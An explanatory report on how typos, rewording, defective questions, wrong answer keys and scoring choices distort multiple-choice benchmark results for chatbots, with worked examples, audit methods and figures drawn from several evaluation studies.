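# How errors, noise and inconsistencies in multiple-choice questions affect chatbot answers

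## What can go wrong in a multiple-choice question put to a chatbot

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that people use through a chat window. Researchers test these models largely with multiple-choice exams, because a computer can mark the answers. The marks are less stable than they look, because a model that gets a question right may get it wrong after someone misspells a word, rewords a sentence, shuffles the options or adds an irrelevant remark. It may also pick an option without comment when the question contradicts itself or none of the options is right.

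Faulty questions are common outside exams. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and read a sample of the queries. They found spelling errors in 9% of the queries, and 11% of the questions were ambiguous because of missing context or spelling. These figures are rough because there were only 96 users, and 6% of them sent 80% of the queries. In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied text on mobile devices, with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%. If that rate is per character, as is usual in typing research, a 90-character question would contain about two errors.

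### The parts of a question

Take a small example:

> A shop has 40 apples. It sells 10 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. How many remain?
> A 25, B 30, C 35, D 15

The stem is everything before the options. The options are the answers offered, the answer key is the option that the test writers mark as correct, and the distractors are the wrong options. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) describe distractors as plausible-sounding choices meant to catch a misunderstanding in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* The three above fit this description. Someone who forgets the afternoon gets 30, someone who forgets the morning gets 35, and 15 is the number sold.

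A perturbation is a deliberate change to a question, made to see whether the model's answer changes. The apple question allows all the common ones:

| Version | Text after the change | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelled | A shpo has 40 appels. It sells 10 in the mornign and 5 in the afternoon. How many remian? | A (25) |
| Reworded | A shop starts the day with 40 apples and sells 10 before noon and 5 after. How many are left? | A (25) |
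| Options reordered | A 15, B 35, C 25, D 30 | C (25) |
| Irrelevant sentence | A shop has 40 apples. Three of the apples are green. It sells 10 in the morning... | A (25) |
| Contradictory | It sells 10 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, 20 in all. | Point out that the figures disagree |
| No correct option | A 24, B 30, C 35, D 15 | Say that no option is right |
| "None of the others" | A None of the others, B 30, C 35, D 15 | A |

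### Changes that keep the meaning and changes that break the question

The first four versions are meaning-preserving changes, because the shop still has 25 apples left and the stem still holds everything needed to work that out. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *Brittlebench*, a test suite that applies such changes to well-known exams: the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to find it disappears. A chatbot should answer 25 every time, whatever letter stands beside it. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, class reordered options as a change of meaning because the correct letter moves, but this report counts them as meaning-preserving because the number of apples stays the same.

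The contradictory version and the version with 24 are defective questions. A defective question has no correct option, has several, contradicts itself or carries a wrong answer key, and the right behaviour is to notice the defect. In the contradictory version, the two sales add up to 15 but the stem gives the total as 20, so either 25 or 20 apples remain, and 20 is not among the options. A model that picks A has ignored half a sentence, yet a tester who kept the old answer key would mark it correct. That tester would also mark a model correct for picking 24 because it is close to the right number.

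"None of the others" belongs with neither group. The question is sound and this option is the only correct one, so a model should choose it. But the number 25 no longer appears, so the model has to reject the other three options instead of recognising the right answer.

The rest of this report depends on distinguishing changes that preserve a question's meaning from changes that break the question. If accuracy falls when the meaning is preserved, the model has a weakness, and some researchers go further and conclude that it only matches patterns. A drop caused by a broken question is not evidence of weakness.

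A single typing error can change a question's correct answer or leave it with none. If 40 becomes 400, the shop has 385 apples left and no option is right. If 10 becomes 20, a slip of one key on the number row, the result is worse. Now 40 minus 20 minus 5 is 15, which is option D, so the question is still sound but has a different answer, and a model that does the sum properly loses the mark. A program that adds random typos to an exam will cause both problems unless someone prevents it. Hu and colleagues do so by excluding every number from their keyboard errors. They also change only the stem and restore the option letters exactly as they were. Romanou and colleagues keep typos out of equations.

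Changes to the wording can also remove information a question needs. Romanou and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-5, to judge 2,400 questions altered by their four riskiest changes (typos, deleted small words, words run together and words split apart). GPT-5 found that five of them, about 0.2%, had lost something essential. The changes had damaged logical phrases such as "greater than", small words that relate two quantities, mathematical notation and scientific constants.

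The true rate is probably higher than that. Three human experts labelled a smaller set, and the judge agreed with them on 94% of it. If that figure refers only to whether a question is broken, nearly all the disagreements must be over questions that the humans flagged and the judge passed, because the judge flags almost nothing. The human estimate would then be nearer 6%. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 4.3 percentage points in the same experiments, so it matters a good deal which estimate is right.

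In one test by Hu and colleagues, the result clearly depended on whether they counted questions whose meaning had changed. The test imitated a dictation tool that compresses speech into terse textbook prose. This rewording lowered accuracy across six benchmarks by 24% in relative terms, but by 15% when they counted only the questions that an LLM judge rated as still asking the same thing. Excluding the other questions removed more than a third of the apparent drop.

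### How text becomes tokens

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives these numbers rather than letters. Many common words are single tokens, but other words can be split in odd places. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the examples of "bury", which becomes "b" and "ury", and "Ostriches", which becomes four pieces. Capitals, spaces and neighbouring characters can also change the tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that differ in these ways, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens to cover them.

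This is why a typo can affect a model more than a human reader. A person easily recognises "youneg" as "young" with a stray letter. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" is split into two, "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to youth. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that typos tend to do more harm with tokenizers that favour whole words, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments.

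Models use context to correct for much of this damage. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word ("a young swan" should produce "cygnet"). For each model, they kept only the definitions it got right, then put one stray character into the most important word of each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and to 95% for the version with 27 billion.

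They also looked for the parts of the network that correct typos. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos lowered the small model's score on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, but it also lowered the score on clean ones from 100% to 84%. The neurons that help the model read "appels" as "apples" therefore probably also help it read correctly spelled words.

### Answering at once, or reasoning first

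Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The simplest way to get an exam answer out of this is to end the text with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters. If S is the whole text up to that point, the model's answer is

answer = the letter t in {A, B, C, D} for which P(t | S) is largest.

This is direct answering, and reading the answer from the probabilities in this way is called log-likelihood scoring, one of several ways to score a model. The probabilities also help explain why a trivial change can flip the answer to one question but not another. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.46 and B a probability of 0.40 on the apple question. A misspelling that moves 0.05 from A to B makes the answer wrong. If A had started at 0.90, the model would still have chosen A, and a tester would have seen no effect from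 the misspelling.

Even with the formula, a tester has to decide which token to look up for each answer letter. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, for example, have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space before it, numbers 35 and 423 in the vocabulary. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tried both. On the same questions from the MMLU exam, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 61.5% without the space and 63.9% with it.

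In normal use, a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, computing new probabilities after each one. This lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought. For example, it might write "40 − 10 = 30, 30 − 5 = 25" and then the letter A. Each token depends on the text before it, so the model can use the 25 when it chooses the letter. Many recent models reason this way by default, in a "thinking" stage before the visible answer. In *Mind the Gap*, written reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.9% to 70.1%. It also reduced the effect of the space from 2.5 points to about half a point, which was no longer statistically significant.

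It is less clear whether reasoning protects a model against faulty input. Hu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-8B, with its thinking stage on and off, on 164 school arithmetic problems that ask for a number instead of offering options. Random wrong letters lowered its score by 7.3 points with thinking off and had no measurable effect with thinking on. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice exams with typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Its score fell by 2.8 points without written reasoning and by 2.4 with it, so reasoning gave hardly any protection.

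The two experiments differ in model, task and kind of error, so their results need not conflict. The second may also not have fully separated the two conditions. *Brittlebench* describes a set-up in which models are prompted for the answer letter, but the instruction in its appendix lets them reason freely before giving it. If the "without reasoning" condition used that instruction, the experiment compared some reasoning with more reasoning, and a small difference would be expected. Readers need the exact prompt to tell which of the two conditions a claim about robustness applies to.

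### The exams, and what people use them for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare models. Five multiple-choice benchmarks come up again and again:

- MMLU has four-option questions from 57 fields, from school subjects to law and medicine.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options and more questions that take several steps.
- ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong.
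- GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away.
- MedQA draws on medical licensing exams.

Scores on such exams steer real decisions, since people consult leaderboards when they choose a model. By the count of Balepur and colleagues, multiple-choice tasks made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on a popular leaderboard for open models. Small disturbances can reorder such a table. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models before and after each of their perturbations, and in 63% of cases a single perturbation changed the order. (Any swap among the six counts, including one between two models that were nearly level.)

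People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions in daily life. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to judge or compare answers, the closest task to an exam question. Robustness on exams may therefore be a poor guide to robustness in use, and some evidence suggests that exams overstate it. Across all the typing and speech disturbances that Hu and colleagues tried, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro and 4.3 points on arithmetic problems without options. Their models were all small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the losses may differ in size for the leading chatbots. A smaller loss on multiple-choice questions is plausible, since the options show a model what kind of answer to look for even when the stem is garbled.

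The exams also contain defects that testers did not introduce. Balepur and colleagues reproduce an MMLU question that they present as unanswerable. It asks how many energy levels the nuclide manganese-55 has and offers 3, 5, 8 and 4 as options, with 3 marked correct. If a model switches from 3 to 5 when someone misspells "nuclide", the switch counts as a failure of robustness, even though the question has no right answer.

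## Finding errors and ambiguity already in the questions

Questions other than the manganese one also have faults. Published exams contain wrong answer keys, questions with two defensible answers, and questions about a picture that nobody copied along with the text. A tester therefore has to audit the questions (check them for such faults) before perturbing any.

### How to audit a set of questions

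An audit has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample. If 5% of the questions are faulty, a sample of 400 gives the rate to within about two percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about four.
2. Have people who know the subject answer each question without seeing the key. Someone who has seen it may look for reasons why it is right.
3. Where their answer differs from the key, or they cannot settle on one answer, look up the original source and classify the fault.
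4. Correct or remove the defective questions, and report the model's score before and after.

For the third step, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, offer a useful order of checks. Their annotators ask whether the stem is clear, then whether the options are clear, then how many options are correct, and finally whether the single correct option is the key. Each check catches a different fault:

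| Fault | How it came about in MMLU |
| --- | --- |
| Unclear stem | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is not in the question |
| Unclear options | A copying error turned part of a chemistry question into option A and cut off option D |
| No correct option | Someone may have dropped the right answer when reducing five options to four |
| Several correct options | A logic question offers the same formula twice, with and without brackets, and accepts only one |
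| Wrong key | The source gives B as the answer, but MMLU has C |

Balepur and colleagues, in their 2025 review, recommend that researchers also use the checklists teachers follow when writing exams, which cover cues that give the answer away as well as errors. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, identified four rules on one such list that the manganese question breaks. One rule requires exactly one correct option, and breaking it is serious. Another requires numbers to be in order, but breaking that one does little harm because anyone who knows the answer can still find it among 3, 5, 8 and 4. An audit should count such writing flaws separately from defects, because a badly written question can still have one right answer.

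### How many questions are faulty

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects, and found that a little over 9% were faulty. They estimate a lower rate, 6.49%, for the whole exam because the subjects differ in size and the sample gave each the same weight. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. Ten leading models of the time scored 55 to 60% on virology, but 86 to 93% on its sound questions.

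The audit also changed the ranking. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. However, only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, and the ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers, a gap of three questions between the best and the worst.

The exam is no longer a leading test, but Gema and colleagues found that some of these errors persist in MMLU-Pro. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, then traced wrong keys in newer benchmarks back to MMLU-Pro and to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The wrong keys spread because people build new tests from old ones.

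*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) audited MedQA by giving its 1,273 test questions to o1 and comparing the 63 it missed with the current versions in the question banks they came from. Fourteen lacked a figure that the answer depends on. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. One describes a baby with a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and the answer marked correct is a genetic deletion. The corrected version adds that she has muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure. Without that sign, the mother's drinking during pregnancy is also a plausible cause.

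Of o1's 63 apparent errors on MedQA, 26 (41%) came from faults in the exam. The audit left out the 1,210 questions that o1 got right, so 41% is not MedQA's error rate. The 26 faulty questions make up 2% of the exam, and the true share is at least that high.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, shows how much the choice of questions matters. The auditor was itself a model, Claude Opus 5.5. It judged 612 questions without knowing how any model had answered them, and 125 of its flags survived a second look:

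- Of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, it flagged 60, or 13%.
- Of 94 questions that every model missed and on which at least eight gave the same wrong answer, it flagged 59, or 63%.
- That leaves at most 6 flags for the 60 questions drawn from those that every model solved.

An audit of only the missed questions will find a far higher share of faults than the whole exam contains. Of the 60 questions flagged where the leading models disagreed, only 4 had an outright wrong answer key, while 39 were ambiguous or flawed and 15 had an equally defensible alternative answer. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points, but the only change in ranking was that two tied models swapped places.

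### Using models to find the faults

Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the search for faulty questions, with poor results in 2024. The best set-up that Gema and colleagues tried, Claude 3 Opus with passages from Wikipedia, caught 83% of the faulty questions, but judging by its other scores, only about one in six of the questions it flagged was actually faulty.

Land and Bikel instead used the pattern of answers from 114 models. They assume that the chance of a model matching the key on a given question is

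P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The other two numbers are limits: c is the chance for a very weak model and d the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often and d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. The method fits the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flags the question if d = 0 fits better.

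Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, leaving aside matters of opinion, 95% had a wrong key. A much simpler rule, counting how many of the ten best models reject the key, reached 91.5%. But both figures rely on GPT-5.4 to judge which keys were wrong, and it did so by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, both this method and GPT-5.4 will label a correct key wrong. The same concern applies to *From Small to Large*, where the auditor's own answer matched the models' answer in 45 of the cases where most models agreed on an answer other than the key.

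Other automatic signals miss most faults. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) flagged questions using the probabilities that models give to the options, then compared the flags with expert labels for MMLU. Experts had found nine faulty questions among the 373, and the signals found between two and four of them. Models are also better at checking a question's form than at making judgements about it. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, two of three models agreed almost perfectly with experts on which stems had negative wording, but not on which questions had a conspicuous correct answer.

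It makes sense to use these methods to decide which questions experts should read first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used them this way and, in two benchmarks, found invalid questions that an earlier audit had missed. Experts still need to read a random sample as well, because a method that looks for disagreement cannot detect a faulty question when every model gives the answer marked correct. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, acknowledges this limit in its own audit.

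### Wrong keys limit the score and distort the accuracy drop

Suppose that 5% of the keys in an exam are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer scores 95%, so a model that scores 98% must be reproducing some of the wrong keys. The formula is

score = (1 − w) × t + w × m,

where w is the share of questions with a wrong key, t is the share of the sound questions that the model gets right, and m is the share of the wrong keys that it reproduces. With w = 0.05 and a perfect t of 1, a score of 0.98 requires m = 0.6. If the model misses 1% of the sound questions, it must reproduce 79% of the wrong keys.

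A model may agree with a wrong key innocently, because it learned the same mistake as the test writers from the same textbook. But it may also have seen the exam and its key in training. Land and Bikel found one suspicious case among reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. On questions that ask which of several responses is best, one reward model agreed with 78% of the keys that the method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It could have memorised the keys or been tuned to the benchmark, and its answers alone do not show which.

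The limit on a model's score is less strict for ambiguous questions. If two options are equally good, a model that picks one at random matches the key half the time, so if 5% of a test's questions are like this, the model loses 2.5 points. This is why MMLU's 6.49% error rate does not cap scores at 93.5%. For ArabicMMLU, a similar exam in Arabic, *Jais 3* cites a limit of about 96% because of wrong answer keys.

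Both kinds of fault distort robustness tests. Take 1,000 four-option questions, of which 50 are defective, and a model that knows the answer to every sound question:

| Defect and model | Original score | Perturbed score | Measured drop | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong keys. The model always gives the true answer, and the perturbation makes it slip on a tenth of all questions | 95.0% | 85.7% | 9.3 points | True answers fell by 10 points |
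| Wrong keys. The model has memorised 30 of them, and the perturbation makes it work out the answer instead | 98.0% | 95.0% | 3 points | True answers rose by 3 points |
| Two good options. The model picks one at random each time | 97.5% | 97.5% | None | About 25 flips, none of them a mistake |

In the first case, the error is small. In the second, the tester reports a loss even though the model has improved, and three points is not much less than the 4.3 points Claude Opus 4.5 lost to typos in *Brittlebench*. The third case does not change the accuracy drop, but it inflates any measure that counts flips.

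### What badly written questions do to people

Writing flaws are common in exams for people too. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, only 28.8% of 1,925 exam questions written by university teachers were free of them. *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005) measured their effect on four exams for medical students. Three raters who did not know how the students had done classed between 36% and 65% of the questions as flawed, depending on the exam. The flawed questions were 0 to 15 percentage points harder than standard questions on the same material. Over the four exams, 53% of students passed on the standard questions and 47% on the flawed ones.

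Later work does not find a consistent effect. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* looked at ten kinds of flaw and found their effects "neither systematic nor predictable". In *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (2026), Moore suspects that opposite effects cancel out, since some flaws give the answer away while others confuse the reader.

Moore tested this on 1,230 questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Chinese maths platform for children and an Australian database course, using software to find the flaws. Questions with confusing flaws, such as an ambiguous stem or needless information, took 14% longer to answer on the medical exam, 19% longer on the database course and 29% longer on the maths platform. The average medical question took 86 seconds, so 14% is about 12 seconds. Flaws that give the answer away had no significant effect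 on response time.

However, the confusing questions were not reliably harder. On the medical and maths questions, where difficulty was measured from students' answers, no type of flaw had a significant total effect. People may make up for confusing wording by reading more carefully. A model that has to give a letter at once cannot take extra time, so these results may not apply to it.

### Do models do worse on naturally faulty questions?

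Few studies have compared how models perform on naturally faulty and clean questions, and the main ones do not match the two groups for difficulty. The broadest, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), used language models to check 12 benchmarks against a teachers' list of 19 writing rules. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

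I would not read the eight-point gap as the cost of bad writing, though.

The flawed questions may also cover harder material, and the judging was rough. On individual rules, the best single judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "no flaw".

*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) examines ambiguity in 250 questions from two benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated how plausible each answer was without seeing the other options. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The answer marked correct is "accomplished", but the raters found both "proud" and "relieved" more plausible. In 22.4% of the questions, the answer rated most plausible was not the one marked correct.

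| | Social IQa, other questions | Social IQa, problematic | CommonsenseQA, other questions | CommonsenseQA, problematic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of nine models | 84.1% | 53.8% | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| People | 94.4% | 71.2% | 92.6% | 70.4% |

Palta and colleagues conclude that the problematic questions hurt models more than people. Their figures support this for Social IQa, where models lost 30 points and people lost 23, but not for CommonsenseQA, where models lost 19 and people lost 22. Each set had only 28 problematic questions. Some loss was also inevitable, because the questions were selected for having human ratings that contradict the answer key.

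The best evidence on natural typos comes from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a text. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. It labelled 30.9% of the stems as having typos or grammatical errors and 8.0% of the questions as having several correct options. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 62% overall, 59% where the stem had such errors and 54% where the stem was incoherent. It scored higher, at 65%, where the distractors had errors, presumably because the errors made the wrong options look worse.

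Part of the three-point difference for stems probably has another cause. HellaSwag draws on two sources, video captions and how-to articles. The captions have errors in twice as many stems, and models score lower on caption questions in general.

### Correcting or removing the faulty questions

Correcting questions can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by a language model to MMLU questions, and Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with a "wrong" option that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change". When the same researchers asked three models to repair the writing flaws in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

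Removing faulty questions is safer, as long as the tester does not remove only those the model missed. Removing the 26 faulty MedQA questions that o1 missed would raise its score from 95% to 97%, but any faulty questions it happened to get right would still count in its favour.

Typos that leave the answer intact could be kept, since real users make typos too, but Chizhov and colleagues and the *BenchMarker* team would both rather test such noise separately. This matters in a robustness test because if a third of the "clean" stems already contain errors, the original score already reflects noisy text, and the drop in accuracy will understate the effect of typos.

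## Scoring the answers and measuring robustness

Once the defective questions are gone, a tester has to mark each response right or wrong and then turn the marks into a measure of robustness. Suppose a chatbot answers the apple question correctly with "The shop has 25 apples left." A program that searches for an option letter will mark this wrong because it doesn't contain one. An LLM judge, a second language model that compares the reply with the answer key, will mark it right. Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of the four option letters instead of the reply. If a misspelling makes the chatbot answer in a sentence instead of a letter, the letter search will show a fall in accuracy even though the answer is still correct.

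### Reading the answer from the probabilities

Log-likelihood scoring comes in two forms, and *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) used both. One is the comparison of letter probabilities described earlier, for which the model sees the stem and all the options. In the other, the model sees only the stem, and the scorer measures how likely the model is to continue with the text of each option:

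score = (1/n) × sum of log P(token | stem, earlier tokens of the option)

Here n is the number of tokens in the option. Every extra token lowers the total, so without the division a long option would tend to score lower than a short one.

Scoring by option text makes some robustness tests meaningless. The prompt never shows the options together, so changing their order cannot change the model's answer, and the model will look perfectly robust to reordering. The option "None of the others" also makes no sense when the other options are missing from the prompt.

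Log-likelihood scoring gives a number as well as an answer, so a tester can see the effect of a typo that lowers the probability of the right letter from 0.90 to 0.70 without changing the answer. But the number may not match what the model would write. If a chatbot is about to begin its reply with "The shop has", it assigns little probability to any letter, and the scorer ends up comparing four very small numbers.

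Scoring models that reason before answering takes an extra step. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), two of the models wrote their reasoning, and the researchers then looked up the probabilities of the answer letters. Their software returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so a letter outside those 20 counted as having zero probability. Ties went to the alphabetically first letter, which favours A. The researchers excluded questions with no readable answer from the accuracy calculation.

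Leaving unreadable answers out of the score can hide a loss of accuracy in a robustness test. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and misspellings then stop it from giving a readable answer to ten of those 80. If the tester leaves the ten out, accuracy falls from 80% to 78% (70 out of 90), a drop of 2 points. If the tester counts them as wrong, accuracy falls to 70%, a drop of 10 points.

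### Finding the letter in a written answer

Most testers let the model write a reply, then use fixed rules to find the answer in it. The standard program for MMLU-Pro looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. If its earlier searches fail, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. That letter is close to a random choice, because "I" and "A" are also English words. For example, if the earlier searches fail on a reply that ends "but I cannot be sure", the program would record option I.

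How often a rule finds an answer in a reply depends on the model. In *ABCD* (2026), the main rule found an answer in over 95% of most models' replies to MMLU-Pro, but in only 70 to 80% of the replies from two DeepSeek models. Comparing those two with the others would partly measure how the models phrase their answers.

Rules can also extract the wrong letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five patterns that its program tries in order. As printed, the first takes whatever letter follows the word "answer", so it would read "The answer is B" as choice I, from the "i" in "is". This probably did little harm, because the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read each reply and used the rules only when it gave no result. GPT-4o-mini's task was to report which letter the model chose. A judge model usually sees the answer key as well, which may make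 it more likely to read a vague reply as the right answer.

On multiple-choice questions, it is mostly small models that give replies the scoring rules cannot parse. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), medium and large models often gave almost no such replies. On maths problems without options, however, Llama 3 70B gave a badly formatted answer more than 60% of the time. Scoring by rules therefore exaggerates the difference between results on a multiple-choice exam and results on the same questions in open form.

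A perturbation can also change how often the rules fail. If a question includes an irrelevant remark, the model may comment on it, and a longer reply contains more stray letters. A tester should therefore report the number of unreadable replies for every version and always count these replies as wrong.

Two scores on the same exam may come from different scoring methods. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), the original MMLU program supports only log-likelihood scoring, the HELM toolkit compares the cleaned-up reply with the answer key, and OpenCompass relies mainly on a model to score replies.

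Researchers can check a scorer by comparing its marks with human marks on a sample of replies. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared a rule-based scorer and an LLM judge with one person's marks on 1,200 replies, 100 from each of three models on each of four benchmarks. For a robustness test, the sample should include replies to the perturbed questions, since a scorer that works on the original questions may fail on the perturbed ones.

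### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported came from how they scored the answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (school science) and the hardest part of GPQA. The other three ask for written answers.

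The researchers used 12 templates for the multiple-choice questions, where a template is the fixed text around a question. The templates differ in their instructions, option labels (letters in eight, numbers in four) and answer format. The format in one is "I have chosen option [choice]". The researchers scored the open models' answers by log-likelihood, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge every model's written replies against the answer key.

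On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% by log-likelihood, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge's marks gave an average of 90% and a standard deviation of half a point. A score of 25% is what guessing gives on four options, so under at least one template the scorer was probably not reading the model's choice at all. If the model is about to write "I have chosen option B", for instance, its next token is "I" and the probabilities of the letters mean little. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 under the judge. That must be a mistake, because 12 scores spread over 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

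They also checked whether the templates changed the ranking of the models. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two rankings. It is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. Averaged over all pairs of templates, the results were:

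| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Only the first two columns can be compared fairly, because the last is higher partly as a result of also including stronger models. On ARC-Challenge, all three commercial models score higher on average than all four open ones, and such a gap keeps much of the ranking the same even if the order within each group changes.

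Recent progress in the models does not explain the stability, because the average score of Llama 2 7B, an older model, rose from 37% to 56% and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8. On MATH, a set of written maths problems, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. The rules for MATH recognise equivalent expressions, so the problem is poor rules rather than the use of rules.

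The experiment does not fully support the conclusion that sensitivity is largely an artefact, though. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed the text around the question but not the stem or the wording of the options. They did not test misspellings, rewording of the question or irrelevant facts. The rank correlation on GPQA was also only 0.50 under the judge, so the order of the four open models still depended heavily on the template.

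Their own human check shows more instability than the averages do, because gains on some questions offset losses on others in an average. Three students marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark under all 12 templates. The mark was the same every time for 86% of questions on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA and only 52% on GPQA. This is a strict test, and with 50 questions the 52% could be off by 14 points. Still, the model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling does not explain why its answers to about half the GPQA questions switched between right and wrong.

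Sensitivity also appears in studies that do not use log-likelihood scoring. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) had nine open models write answers to MMLU-Pro under ten different prompts. Each model's accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, even after they dropped one prompt that hurt every model. Some of this variation comes from whether the prompt asked for written reasoning rather than from its wording. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) give clearer evidence in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They had an LLM judge grade every answer and still found many flips when they put meaningless text before the questions.

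Hua and colleagues show that testers can learn little about a model from a large spread across templates under log-likelihood scoring. A tester who finds such a spread should score the model's written answers before attributing it to the model.

### Whether the judge is itself sensitive

If the judge's verdicts depend on how its own instructions are worded, it adds a new source of error. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw an item under two instructions that ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also saw each instruction twice, because a judge may disagree with itself even when nothing changes. The cost of rewording is

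agreement between the two wordings − agreement with itself on the same wording.

A negative result means that rewording changes verdicts more than simply asking again does.

| Task | Average cost of rewording |
| --- | --- |
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | −4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

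Much of the coherence figure comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss of agreement fell to 7.4 points. They also warn that a judge that often contradicts itself can look robust on this measure because its agreement is already low and can't fall much further, so they set aside results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

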